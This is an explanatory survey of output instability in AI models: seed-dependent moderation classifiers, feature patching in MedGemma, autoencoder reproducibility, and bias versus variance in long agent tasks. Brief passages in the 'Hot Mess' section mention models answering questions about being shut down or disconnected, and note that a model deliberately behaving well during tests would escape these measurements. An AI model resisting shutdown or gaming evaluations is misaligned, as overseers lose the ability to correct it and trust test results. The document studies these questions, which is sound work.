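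For about 30% of statements, at least one version classified the statement as toxic and at least one did not. As with repeated runs, this conflict rate grows with the number of versions compared. If each of 35 versions had an independent 1% chance of giving a different answer from the usual one, 30% of statements would get at least one different answer, although any two versions would disagree on only 2%. With 35 versions, a 30% conflict rate could mean that two versions disagree, on average, on anywhere from about 2% to 15% of statements. Gomez and colleagues also measured this pairwise rate and describe it as high.

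The statements were also harder to classify than ordinary posts, because several of the collections consist mostly of implicit insults or examples written to fool classifiers. A platform might therefore see fewer conflicts. But difficulty doesn't explain all the conflicts, since the versions often disagreed on statements that human annotators had labelled unanimously.

Conflicts were also more common for some subjects than others. In one large collection, 38% of statements about race got conflicting decisions, compared with 20% of misogynistic or misandrist statements. Gomez and colleagues call this discriminatory because the seed affects the speech and protection of some groups more than others.

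The experiment repeated only the last stage of training, so all the versions shared most of their learning. Repeating the whole process could produce larger differences but would take far more GPU time, and even these small models took hundreds of hours. The results may not apply to current chat models, which are much larger and can follow a written policy.

### Whether a model has one criterion

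A trained model has a fixed criterion in the narrow sense that its weights determine a score for every input, apart from the small numerical differences described earlier. The seed experiment undermines the stronger claim that this criterion comes from the moderation policy or the training data. If a model trained with one seed removes a post and a model trained with another leaves it up, neither the policy nor the data explains the difference. Researchers call such a task underspecified because many different rules fit the data and meet the accuracy target.

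Underspecification also limits what an explanation can establish. If a researcher worked out the exact rule one version uses to separate toxic posts from harmless ones, that rule would describe only that version, because 34 others with about the same accuracy would use somewhat different rules. Marx and colleagues make a similar point about loans, where equally good models could lead to contradictory reasons for refusing the same applicant.

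Gomez and colleagues compare choosing a seed to a judge flipping a coin. The comparison fits the choice of model better than the decisions that follow, since the chosen model will normally treat the same post the same way every time. This makes the problem hard to notice, because a reviewer who reruns the post sees a stable answer. Gomez and colleagues point out that identifying a conflict requires comparing at least two models. A small margin in one model is still a useful warning that a conflict may exist.

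A developer who has trained several versions of a model can take a majority vote, which makes the outcome depend less on any one seed. The vote doesn't give a better reason for the decision, since a post could still be removed by 18 votes to 17. The system could instead decline to decide whenever a competing model disagrees. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) notes that the share of undecided cases would then equal the ambiguity. At the conflict rate in the moderation experiment, human moderators would have to decide up to three in ten statements.

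## Experiments on features inside the model

Researchers can examine what changes inside an open model when its answer changes, whereas boundary maps and retrained copies show only where answers change. They record the model's internal activity for two wordings of the same prompt that get opposite answers, and use a sparse autoencoder to find the features that differ. They then change one of those features, run the remaining layers and check whether the answer changes.

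A causal claim depends on the last step, changing the feature. In their study of chest X-ray questions, Sadanandan and Behzadan also compared the model's attention with the regions that radiologists had marked as abnormal. The overlap was 8.4% for questions whose answers flipped and 14.2% for the others. Poor attention may cause flips, but a faint abnormality could cause both. Changing one feature while keeping the image, the question and the rest of the model's activity fixed rules out such common causes. If the answer then changes, the feature affected the answer for that input.

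### Feature 3818

Sadanandan and Behzadan collected 158 cases in which MedGemma 4B clearly flipped its answer about an X-ray from Boston when the question was reworded. The answer went from yes to no in 94 cases and from no to yes in 64. They compared the model's features under the two wordings at layer 17 of 34, at the last token before the answer. Feature 3818 was consistently among those that changed most. In a question about pleural effusion, it was almost inactive for the original wording and rose by 268 units for the new one.

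They then varied the wording while keeping the image the same:

| Wording | Activity of Feature 3818 |
|---|---|
| "Is there evidence of X?" | 302–386 |
| "Is X present?" | 280–340 |
| "Can you see X?" | 0–50 |
| "Does this show X?" | 0–50 |

The model tended to answer no when the feature was active. Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that the feature responds to formal rather than casual phrasing. To rule out a response to the word "evidence", they tested other formal and casual questions. The feature's activation was 342 for "Is there radiographic evidence of X?" and 68 for "Any evidence of X here?". It was 312 for "Is cardiomegaly present?" and 23 for "Big heart?".

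Formality is a plausible explanation, but the first word is a simpler one that these tests don't rule out. All the wordings with high values begin with "Is", and none of those with low values do. Testing formal questions that begin with another word would help distinguish between the two explanations.

The change in Feature 3818 correlated at 0.71 with the change in s, the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". To test for a causal effect, Sadanandan and Behzadan used activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal activity during a run:

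patched activity = activity for the new wording − (change in Feature 3818) × (direction of Feature 3818)

The patch returns the feature to its value under the original wording and leaves everything else unchanged. They measured how much of the gap in s between the two wordings it closed. If s was 1.5 for the original question and −1.5 for the rewording, closing 45% of the gap would move s from −1.5 to −0.15, and the answer would still be no.

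On average, the patch closed 44.8% of the gap, with a confidence interval from 40.1% to 49.5%. It fully reversed the flip in 23 of the 158 cases, or 15%. The average shift was 1.31 logits, which implies a typical gap of about 2.9 logits. If the boundary lay about halfway across that gap, the model gave each of its two contradictory answers a probability of around 80%, so these flips were not near-ties that rounding can reverse.

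Sadanandan and Behzadan applied the same patch to 158 pairs of wordings that had not flipped, and the margin moved by only 0.03. They take this as evidence that the patch targets the cause of the flips. This control is weak because the patch only undoes a change in Feature 3818, so it would do almost nothing to these pairs if the feature hardly changed in them.

### Clamping the feature

In a second, more convincing experiment, Sadanandan and Behzadan clamped Feature 3818, setting it to zero for every input. On 4,407 Boston questions, the flip rate per question fell from 15.6% to 10.8%, a relative reduction of 31%, so about 210 fewer questions had a flip. Accuracy fell from 78.2% to 76.9%, or about 57 fewer correct answers. Clamping a different feature with similar average activity left the flip rate at 15.4%, so the improvement depends on which feature is clamped. On the X-rays from Valencia,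 clamping Feature 3818 cut the flip rate from 42.4% to 33.8%.

The benchmark's check for equivalent meaning left 3,266 questions. The Boston test used more than that, so it probably included some rewordings that changed the meaning, and a different answer to those could be right.

Clamping may also increase false alarms, which matter to a radiologist. If an active Feature 3818 makes the model less likely to answer yes, holding it at zero should produce more yes answers, including incorrect ones. Sadanandan and Behzadan acknowledge that they did not measure changes in false positives and false negatives.

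### What the unreversed flips imply

The patch left 135 of the 158 flips in place, as one would expect if a rewording shifts many features slightly and their effects add up. Feature 3818 contributes a large share in some cases and little in others. In 43 cases the patch closed less than a quarter of the gap, so something else must account for most of the change. The feature had changed by 82 units on average where the patch closed little of the gap, compared with 241 where it closed much of it.

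Even for rewordings classed as changes of register (level of formality), clamping Feature 3818 cut the flip rate only from 18.7% to 12.1%, or by about a third. If formality affected the answer only through this feature, clamping it should have removed nearly all of these flips.

Sadanandan and Behzadan report that clamping any one of the five features that changed most reduced the flip rate by between 18% and 31%, with Feature 3818 producing the 31% reduction. If the five effects were independent, they would account for at least 103% of the flips, so they seem to overlap.

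Features that predict flips do not necessarily cause them. Apart from Feature 3818, the five best predictors scored between 0.63 and 0.68 at telling flips from non-flips, where guessing scores 0.5. Clamping all five together reduced the flip rate by only 10%.

Even with full access to the model, a researcher can rarely explain a particular flip fully. In the 23 cases where undoing that one change was enough to reverse the flip, there is good evidence that the answer changed because the question was formal. In most of the other cases, formality is at best part of the reason.

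### The autoencoder's base model

An autoencoder fits the activity of the model it was trained on. Sadanandan and Behzadan took theirs from GemmaScope 2, a public collection from Google. They say in the main text that both the collection and MedGemma 4B are based on Gemma 2. In the appendix, they give the autoencoder's name as "gemma-scope-2-4b-it" and say that MedGemma 4B has 34 layers, the same number Khatri (2026) reports for Gemma-3-4B in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*. The autoencoder and MedGemma therefore probably both derive from Gemma 3, and the "2" in the name probably refers to the second edition of the collection, though the matching depth doesn't prove this.

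The autoencoder's name suggests that Google trained it on the general chat model and not on MedGemma, which has had further medical training, even if the base model is the same. This casts some doubt on the claim that the direction is one of MedGemma's natural units, but it matters little for the interventions, which test the effect of subtracting that fixed direction from MedGemma's own activity.

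The paper's comparison of layers has a similar problem. The paper reports that Feature 3818 was most active, and predicted flips best, at layer 17. But collections of this kind normally have a separate autoencoder for each layer, with its own numbering, so Feature 3818 at layer 10 may be unrelated to Feature 3818 at layer 17. If the layer-17 autoencoder was instead applied at every layer, the comparison would favour layer 17.

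### Tracing a change of political stance

A broader method, often called causal tracing, replaces the whole vector at a chosen position and layer instead of a single feature. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) applied it to political opinions. Huang, Padó and Weeber asked four open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters to rate their agreement with 239 policy statements on a scale from 1 to 7. They then rewrote the statements in six ways. Four were meant to preserve the meaning, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one or starting it with "What the organizers should be able to request is...". The other two reversed it, for example by adding "not".

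Each model rated each statement 30 times at a temperature of 0.8. For Gemma-3-4B, rewrites that preserved the meaning moved the average rating by 0.63 to 1.23 points, depending on the type of rewrite. Repeated sampling of one wording moved a rating by at most 0.42. The larger model in each family changed sides less often, but it also gave clear answers less often. Huang and colleagues counted a change of sides only when both versions got a clear answer, so a model that gives more neutral ratings looks more stable on this measure.

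For the tracing, they ran the rewritten statement and replaced the vector at the prompt's last position with the one from the original statement. They then measured how much of the difference between the two sets of rating probabilities disappeared. Replacing the full output of a middle or later layer restored the original ratings best. Replacing the output of just the attention step, or just the layer's other step, worked much less well.

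As with Liu and Chu's steering test, a replacement just before the end must restore the original rating whatever caused the change. How early the replacement starts to work is more informative, because it indicates when the effect of the wording has reached the last position. Huang and colleagues say that their method finds where a replacement is sufficient to restore the rating, not where the shift originates.

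The researchers also found similar patterns for all the rewrites they traced and suggest a largely shared mechanism. The evidence for this is thin, because late replacement would restore the rating under almost any mechanism. For the two larger models, they traced only rewrites that reversed the meaning, and only pairs where the rating had correctly reversed. Those results show how the models process a real change in meaning, so only the results for the two smaller models are relevant to output instability.

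One patching study replaces a whole vector, which can restore nearly all of the original answer but doesn't show which of the vector's contents mattered. The other replaces a single feature, which narrows down what mattered but typically recovers less than half of the change.

### A count inside the model and a different count in the output

A model's internal state may not predict its answer, even when researchers can read that state. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, gave small models a list of the word "apple" repeated ten times and asked how many times the word appeared. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. Two larger Qwen models answered correctly.

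Venkatesh then trained probes, simple models that predict a quantity from another model's internal activity. In Llama-3.2-1B, the probes recovered the number of words almost perfectly from the first layer onwards, including at the layer where the wrong answer took over. Venkatesh concludes that the model holds the correct count but fails to pass it to the output.

That conclusion may be too strong. The probes were trained on lists of 3 to 15 words, and the prompt got longer as the count rose. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting the prompt's length, which the model may never use to answer the question. The information is clearly present, but that doesn't prove the model has counted.

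To find where the wrong answer came from, Venkatesh applied the model's final scoring step to the vectors at earlier layers and noted which number scored highest. In Llama-3.2-1B, one processing step in layer 14 changed the highest-scoring number from 12 to 8 for every tested list of 8 to 15 words. Venkatesh describes this step as overwriting a correctly encoded count, but the highest-scoring number before the step was 12, which is also wrong for a list of ten.

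Removing the step did not correct the model's counting. It still answered 8 for lists of nine, ten and eleven words. Its answer changed from 8 to 16 for lists of twelve and fifteen words, and from the correct 8 to 7 for a list of eight. In Llama-3.2-3B, replacing the output of a similar step with its average output on another task brought the answers closer to the correct counts, with 11 for lists of both ten and eleven words and 13 for a list of twelve.

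Rewording the instruction also changed the answer. Llama-3.2-3B answered 14 to the original instruction, 8 to two rewordings, and 10, the correct number, to two others. Just before the critical step, the leading number was 10 for both the original instruction, which led to a wrong answer, and the "how many" version, which led to the right one. It was 8 for the other rewording that led to the right answer. A reviewer who could see this internal reading still could not tell which answer the model was about to give.

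### Numerical noise in the readings

Internal readings would be of little use for explaining flips if they changed with every batch size or number format. Khatri tested whether they do, using 768 probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The probes were trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. Khatri trained each probe on activity from one serving configuration, then compared its classifications of the same texts across batch sizes and number formats.

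When the probes read the last token of the prompt, 0.076% (about one in 1,300) of their classifications changed between configurations. Accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points. In the 32-bit format, changing the batch size altered none of 201,960 classifications.

Probe classifications were less stable when taken while the model was generating text. By the twentieth generated token, 2.8% of them differed between runs. The rate was 12.9% where the two runs had produced different tokens and 0.15% where the tokens matched at every position Khatri checked, so almost all of the differences came from changes in the generated text. Accuracy changed by only 0.31 points at the twentieth token, so, as in the benchmark studies, the average did not show much of this instability.

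In the BF16 format, changing the batch size alone altered 2.1% of the models' first tokens but only 0.14% of the probes' classifications. Khatri attributes the difference to margins, which are usually wider for a probe choosing between two well-separated classes than for a model choosing among some 100,000 tokens.

This is reassuring about readings of a fixed prompt, but the two tasks were fairly easy, and Khatri expects probes for harder safety tasks to be more sensitive. The study didn't test sparse autoencoders. The type used on MedGemma has a hard threshold for each feature, so a tiny change could switch off a feature that is just above its threshold. Feature 3818's values were around 300 for formal questions and under 50 for casual ones, so rounding is unlikely to explain its effects.

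### Autoencoders trained with different seeds

The choice of features raises more serious doubts. Paulo and Belrose (2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activity from the same model, in the same order, changing only the random seed that set their starting weights. An autoencoder stores two vectors for each feature, one that detects it and one that writes it back into the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose matched the features of the two autoencoders in each pair, and counted a feature as shared if both its vectors matched the same feature in the other autoencoder with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

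Autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features across seeds, while smaller ones trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%. The threshold for counting features as shared was a cosine of 0.7, or an angle of about 45 degrees, which isn't especially strict. Even after comparing nine seeds, about 35% of the Pythia features appeared in only one autoencoder.

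Many of the unshared features looked meaningful, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder usefully divides up a model's activity but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

Earlier results were more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier studies that found over 90% of features shared used smaller autoencoders of a different type. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with that type.

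In response, several groups tried in 2025 to make the features more repeatable. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), Fel and colleagues tied features to examples in the data, and Gadgil and colleagues combined several autoencoders. To study how much the unstable features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% in at most 5%.

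The unstable features had little effect on the model. Removing them did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable features. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words. More training reduced their share but didn't eliminate them.

Gerasimov and colleagues propose that unstable features often describe the same region in different ways. If a model uses a plane within its space of activity, any two different directions in that plane can serve as axes, and each seed may produce a different pair. The plane is then reproducible even though the individual features are not. They reproduced this effect with artificial data, but say it may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

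A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct its input well without learning repeatable features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction after 5 million tokens was already close to that of the large run, but only 2% of features met a strict test for a match. That share rose to 29% at 50 million tokens. They also prove that the features converge if, among other conditions, there is only one best set of features and training finds it, but more data can't make up for the lack of a unique best set.

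Automatic descriptions also don't guarantee that a feature reflects something the model has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on an untrained GPT-2 model with random weights. Few of the features were stable across seeds, but their descriptions could still score well in automatic tests.

Sadanandan and Behzadan acknowledge that a new autoencoder might number its features differently, but expect one with the same role to appear. This seems likely for Feature 3818 because it has a large effect on the output, and the features with large effects in GPT-2 were mostly stable. The type of autoencoder used on MedGemma also produced fairly stable features in GPT-2, with 60–62% in the most stable group and 3–5% in the least stable. But GPT-2 is much older and smaller than MedGemma. A direct test would be to train several autoencoders on MedGemma's activity, look for a direction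 similar to Feature 3818's in each, and repeat the clamping.

Even if no similar feature appeared, the clamping result would still hold, because subtracting that direction did reduce flips. But it would be doubtful whether MedGemma has a distinct internal feature for formality.

### Many heuristics instead of one rule

Even with perfect tools, a researcher might find no short rule that explains a model's behavior. In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues argued that language models do arithmetic with many overlapping rules of thumb instead of one general method. Venkatesh's counting study is a more recent but less direct example. Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 for ten repetitions of "apple", "cat" or "X", but correctly answered 10 when the repeated token was "1" or "0". Putting commas between the words corrected the answer from Llama-3.2-3B but not from Llama-3.2-1B. Rules of thumb tied to particular formats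 could explain why the answers depend on details that shouldn't affect a general counting method.

Suppose a model decides whether an X-ray shows fluid by adding up 30 heuristics, each of which raises or lowers s by up to 0.3. One responds to a pale patch at the base of the lung, another to formal wording and a third to the presence of a pacemaker. A researcher could describe the decision accurately by listing all 30 heuristics with their weights, but no description much shorter than that would be accurate. A real model might have thousands of heuristics, some triggered by things that have no name. If the effect of one heuristic depended on which others were active, even the list of weights would be incomplete.

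Because the contributions add up, removing one would usually change the margin but not the answer. That would explain why resetting one feature in MedGemma usually changed the margin without reversing the flip, and why removing one step in Llama-3.2-1B produced another wrong count.

Partial effects like these are also compatible with a single rule. An autoencoder can split one feature into several, so clamping one piece would leave the others active. The five overlapping features in MedGemma could be separate heuristics or pieces of one mechanism. Clamping them in every combination would show how much they overlap, but researchers would still have to find out what activates each one. If the same wordings activated all five, a single mechanism would be more likely, and it might have a short description.

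## Random and systematic error in long tasks

An AI agent that fixes a software bug or changes a flight booking may write thousands of tokens and take dozens of actions before anyone sees the result. Tracing even a one-word answer back to features inside a model is hard, and a long run has far more points at which the outcome could change. Researchers who study long tasks therefore mostly examine the model's behavior rather than its internals. They run each task many times and check whether the model fails in the same way every time or only in some runs. Statisticians call the part of the error that repeats across runs bias, and the part that varies between runs variance.

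In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how the balance between random and systematic error shifts as tasks get longer and models get larger. The title refers to a 2023 essay in which Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, suggested that more intelligent entities behave less coherently.

### Splitting the error

To apply the split to a multiple-choice question, write each answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for every other option. The error of an answer is its squared distance from the correct list. Averaged over many runs,

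error = squared bias + variance

The squared bias is the squared distance between the average answer and the correct one. The variance is the average squared distance between the individual answers and their average. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of a model's total error that is variance:

error-incoherence = (sum of variances over all questions) / (sum of errors over all questions)

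Suppose that a model picks the right option in 60% of runs and the same wrong option in the other 40%. The correct answer is (1, 0) and the average answer is (0.6, 0.4), so the squared bias is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. A right answer has a squared distance of 0.32 from the average and a wrong one 0.72, so the variance is 0.6 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 0.72 = 0.48. Other success rates give:

| Runs with the right answer | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
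|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.62 | 0.18 | 1.80 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 95% | 0.005 | 0.095 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

When there is only one wrong option, error-incoherence equals the share of correct runs. If a model improves from 60% to 95% correct, its variance falls to a fifth of what it was, but its error-incoherence rises because its bias falls proportionally more.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique posted on a discussion forum, objects to the measure for this reason. A model with tiny variance and even smaller bias would count as highly incoherent although it hardly ever goes wrong, while a broken model that always gives the same output would count as perfectly coherent. In a blog post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues explain that they wanted to separate the type of error from its frequency, which a ratio does. That is a fair aim, but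 a reader who sees only the ratio can't tell whether a model has become less reliable.

For tasks that a model either passes or fails, error-incoherence is the chance that a rerun succeeds on a task the model has just failed. When it is high, a reviewer who can recognise a failure can fix most errors by running the task again. Rerunning won't fix or reveal errors that are all bias.

Error-incoherence is a poor measure of randomness in general. A model that guesses evenly among four options has an error-incoherence of only 0.5 by squared error, because its average answer is far from the correct one. If the same model reports a 25% probability for every option in every run, its error-incoherence is zero, although it is no better at identifying the correct answer. The commercial models in the main results reported probabilities, so a model that gave the same uncertain probabilities in every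 run would have appeared to make a systematic error.

For their main multiple-choice results, Hägele and colleagues also use a different distance, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the logarithms of probabilities. They report similar trends with both distances, but the values can differ greatly. For a model that answers with a single letter and is right in 60% of runs, as in the example above, the divergence gives an error-incoherence above 0.999 once zero probabilities are replaced with the researchers' tiny positive value.

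### Tasks and models

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and several sizes of Qwen3, all of them reasoning models. These were current models in the summer of 2025, when the team ran the experiments. They used five kinds of task:

| Test | What the model does | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Answers difficult multiple-choice science questions | The right option |
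| MMLU | Answers multiple-choice questions on general knowledge | The right option |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes 500 reported problems in real software | Code that passes every unit test |
| Model-Written Evals | Answers questions about itself, such as how it views being shut down | The answer with the desired safety property |
| Synthetic task | Imitates, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a curved surface | Reaching the lowest point |

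The first four tests used at least 30 runs per question. On GPQA and MMLU, these came from ten prompts with different worked examples, each run three times. The variance therefore includes the effects of both changing the examples and random sampling. The boundary maps described earlier showed that reordering the examples can be enough to change a model's answers, so someone who sends an identical prompt 30 times may see less variation than the paper reports.

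### Longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues divided the questions into equal groups by a model's average reasoning length and calculated each group's error-incoherence. Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length for all the models they tested. On SWE-bench, it rose with the number of actions.

Models also reason for longer on harder questions, so this comparison mixes length with difficulty. A commenter on the forum critique called the result trivial, arguing that harder tasks produce more random mistakes. The worked example suggests that it isn't quite trivial, because on a question with one tempting wrong answer, a lower success rate goes with lower error-incoherence. Difficulty alone could therefore have lowered error-incoherence instead of raising it.

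In a second comparison, the researchers controlled for differences between questions by splitting each question's runs at the median length and measuring the longer and shorter runs separately. On both GPQA and SWE-bench, accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer runs. If two sets of runs have the same average accuracy, the set with more error-incoherence must have fewer questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, or more variety among its wrong answers.

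Even this doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistent errors. A model may write more in the runs where it gets confused, and the confusion would then explain both the length and the scattered answers. When the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy on GPQA went up and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If length were the cause, a larger budget should have made the errors less consistent. Length is probably more useful as a warning sign than as an explanation, so a reviewer who notices that one run took far longer than usual has some reason to run the task again.

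Open-ended safety questions have no single correct answer, so the researchers converted each reply into a vector that represents its meaning and measured how widely the vectors were spread. Longer reasoning usually went with a wider spread. These vectors can also respond to phrasing, so part of the spread may come from different wordings of the same position. The multiple-choice version gives a clearer case. On a question about being disconnected, which the paper presents as one of the most variable in the set, Sonnet 4 switched between two options in almost every run.

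### Larger models

Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Their errors were also less incoherent on the easiest questions, but on the hardest questions error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though these results were quite noisy.

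They repeated the test with two other model families, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with size, except for Llama 3 on MMLU. The forum critic points out that, in the same results, error-incoherence fell with size in four of Gemma 3's five groups of questions. Both descriptions are accurate. The abstract says that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings", which is true but omits how many settings showed the opposite. The blog post describes the relationship as inconsistent, which is a better summary.

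The analysis assumes that the answer key has no mistakes, but such mistakes might partly explain the trend on easy questions. A good model disagrees with a faulty key in every run, and the formula counts this as bias. Suppose that ten of 1,000 easy questions have a wrong key. If a model gets the other 990 right in 99% of runs, its error-incoherence by squared error is 0.49. If a larger model gets them right in 99.9% of runs, the figure drops to 0.09. The larger model's remaining errors look systematic, but nearly all of them come from mistakes in the key. Nobody has shown that this happened here. Checking the questions that every large model is marked wrong on in every run would help to settle it.

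The synthetic task gave the strongest evidence that variance becomes dominant as models grow. Hägele and colleagues trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate the search program one step at a time. They then ran each model for 2,048 steps from 4,096 different starting points. Bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased, and they conclude that models learn the right target sooner than they learn to follow it steadily. But the models used greedy decoding, and the researchers calculated variance across different starting points. This variance therefore measures how unevenly a model performs across inputs, not how much its answer changes when the input stays fixed.

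The paper also reports a survey about 60 entities, including animals, famous people, companies and AI models. Five people ranked them by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence, which is evidence about how these 11 people use the two words.

### Combining several answers

Averaging the answers from E independent runs divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with o4-mini, using 320 runs of every GPQA question and averaging up to 32 at a time. In the example with 60% correct answers, averaging eight runs cuts the variance from 0.48 to 0.06 and error-incoherence from 0.60 to 0.16, while the squared bias stays at 0.32.

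People usually need one answer rather than an average, so they take a majority vote. If each run is right 60% of the time and there is only one possible wrong answer, a vote among nine runs is right 73% of the time. If each run is right 40% of the time, the vote is right only 27% of the time. Voting makes the answer more stable in both cases, but on questions where the model is usually wrong, it replaces occasional correct answers with a consistent error. Tan and colleagues found that methods based on disagreement between samples fail to detect this kind of error.

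Voting also requires a task that can be restarted. An agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file can't average over several attempts. Hägele and colleagues expect other correction methods to reduce variance too, but they tested only averaging and larger reasoning budgets.

### What the experiments imply about future failures

Hägele and colleagues predict that much more capable systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, through unpredictable misbehaviour, and will be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. The forum critic replies that the experiments can't support this prediction. Most of the tasks have a known right answer, and a model that gets a chemistry question wrong in every run probably lacks some knowledge of chemistry. The small models in the synthetic task also had a high bias because they lacked ability, not because they had a different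 goal.

The paper's experiments also provide little evidence about models that learn to pursue a badly chosen objective. The paper divides bias into a model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what people intended. According to the paper, its tasks probably contained no meaningful gap of the second kind, but such gaps could dominate the errors of capable models. This kind of measurement would also miss a model that deliberately behaved well during tests, because there would be few errors to analyse.

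One commenter defended a weaker form of the inference. A highly capable system with a wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, because it would keep choosing whatever serves that goal, so scattered failures are some evidence against such a goal. The argument is reasonable, but another commenter noted that randomness can also be the best strategy. A perfect player of rock, paper, scissors varies its moves, and a comparison across games would count most of that variation as incoherence.

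These objections arise because bias and variance each cover several kinds of failure. Bias includes missing knowledge, a wrong goal and a faulty answer key. Variance includes near-ties between two answers, sensitivity to the examples in the prompt, and runs that go wrong after an early mistake. These failures need different remedies, and knowing the ratio of bias to variance isn't enough to choose one.

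One of the researchers accepted part of the criticism in a reply under the critique. The researcher suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what the team had measured, and distinguished it from how few errors a model makes and from whether the errors within a single run are related, neither of which the team had studied. The researcher also agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications for superintelligent systems. The later version of the paper uses "error-incoherence" where the critic had quoted "incoherence", but the prediction about industrial accidents is still in the abstract.

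### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An airline that uses an agent for refunds needs it to handle the same request correctly every time. Researchers measure this with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k runs of a task, averaged over tasks. The more common measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of the k runs succeeds.

If an agent has an independent 90% chance of success in every run of every task, its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 43%, while its pass@8is practically 100%. A second agent that always succeeds on the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 90% on both measures. The two agents have the same average, as did the models compared on reworded questions, but the second is much easier to use safely because its owner can find the tasks it fails and give them to someone else.

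The same multiplication applies to the steps within one long task. If a task has 100 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of going right, and a single mistake makes the whole task fail, the agent succeeds 37% of the time. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes succeeds more often. This fits the view of Hägele and colleagues that variance builds up over a run unless something corrects it.

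METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, describes their ability with a time horizon, which is the length of task that an agent completes with a given probability. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR uses both a 50% and an 80% horizon, and the gap between them also indicates how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to complete them reliably rather than sometimes. If an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and is equally likely to fail in every minute's worth of work, its 80% horizon is 77 minutes and its 99% horizon is about three and a half minutes.

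The gap would be wider if the agent also failed some short tasks for reasons unrelated to length. Horizons are also averages over tasks, so comparing them can't separate variance from bias.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, proposed a broader set of measures. They looked at how fields such as aviation and nuclear power judge reliability, and identified four dimensions:

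| Dimension | Question | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when someone runs it again? | Outcomes, actions and costs over five runs of each task |
| Robustness | Does it cope with changed conditions? | Accuracy after rewording, tool faults or new data formats, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Can it tell when it is likely to fail? | The confidence it states after each task, compared with the result |
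| Safety | How harmful are its failures? | A language model checks for broken rules and rates their severity |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them.

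Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, to prevent sampling from causing differences between runs. Reasoning models don't offer this setting, so they ran with their defaults. The remaining variation may not come from the numerical effects described earlier, because the input can also change. GAIA agents consult the live web, and a language model plays the customer in τ-bench, so an agent may read a different page or receive a different message on its second attempt. The scores therefore reflect both the agent and its environment, which is what a user experiences, but they don't isolate the model's contribution.

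Two agent runs usually contained a similar mix of searches, edits and other actions, but the order of those actions matched less well. Resource use also varied. Resource scores on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the research group's public results page, range from 0.68 to 0.81. By the paper's formula, those scores correspond to standard deviations of about 39% and 21% of the average cost.

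Robustness scores were close to the maximum for tool faults and changed formats, but varied more for rewording. These scores compare average accuracy, so they don't reflect gains and losses that cancel out. GPT-4o wrote the rewordings, some with typing errors and abbreviations. The described clean-up removed only leftover formatting and very short texts and did not check that the meaning survived, so some of the lost accuracy may come from rewordings that changed the task.

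### The outcome-consistency score

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent succeeds or fails in the same way over repeated runs. In the final paper, Rabanser and colleagues calculate it for each task as

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and then average over tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and an even split scores 0.

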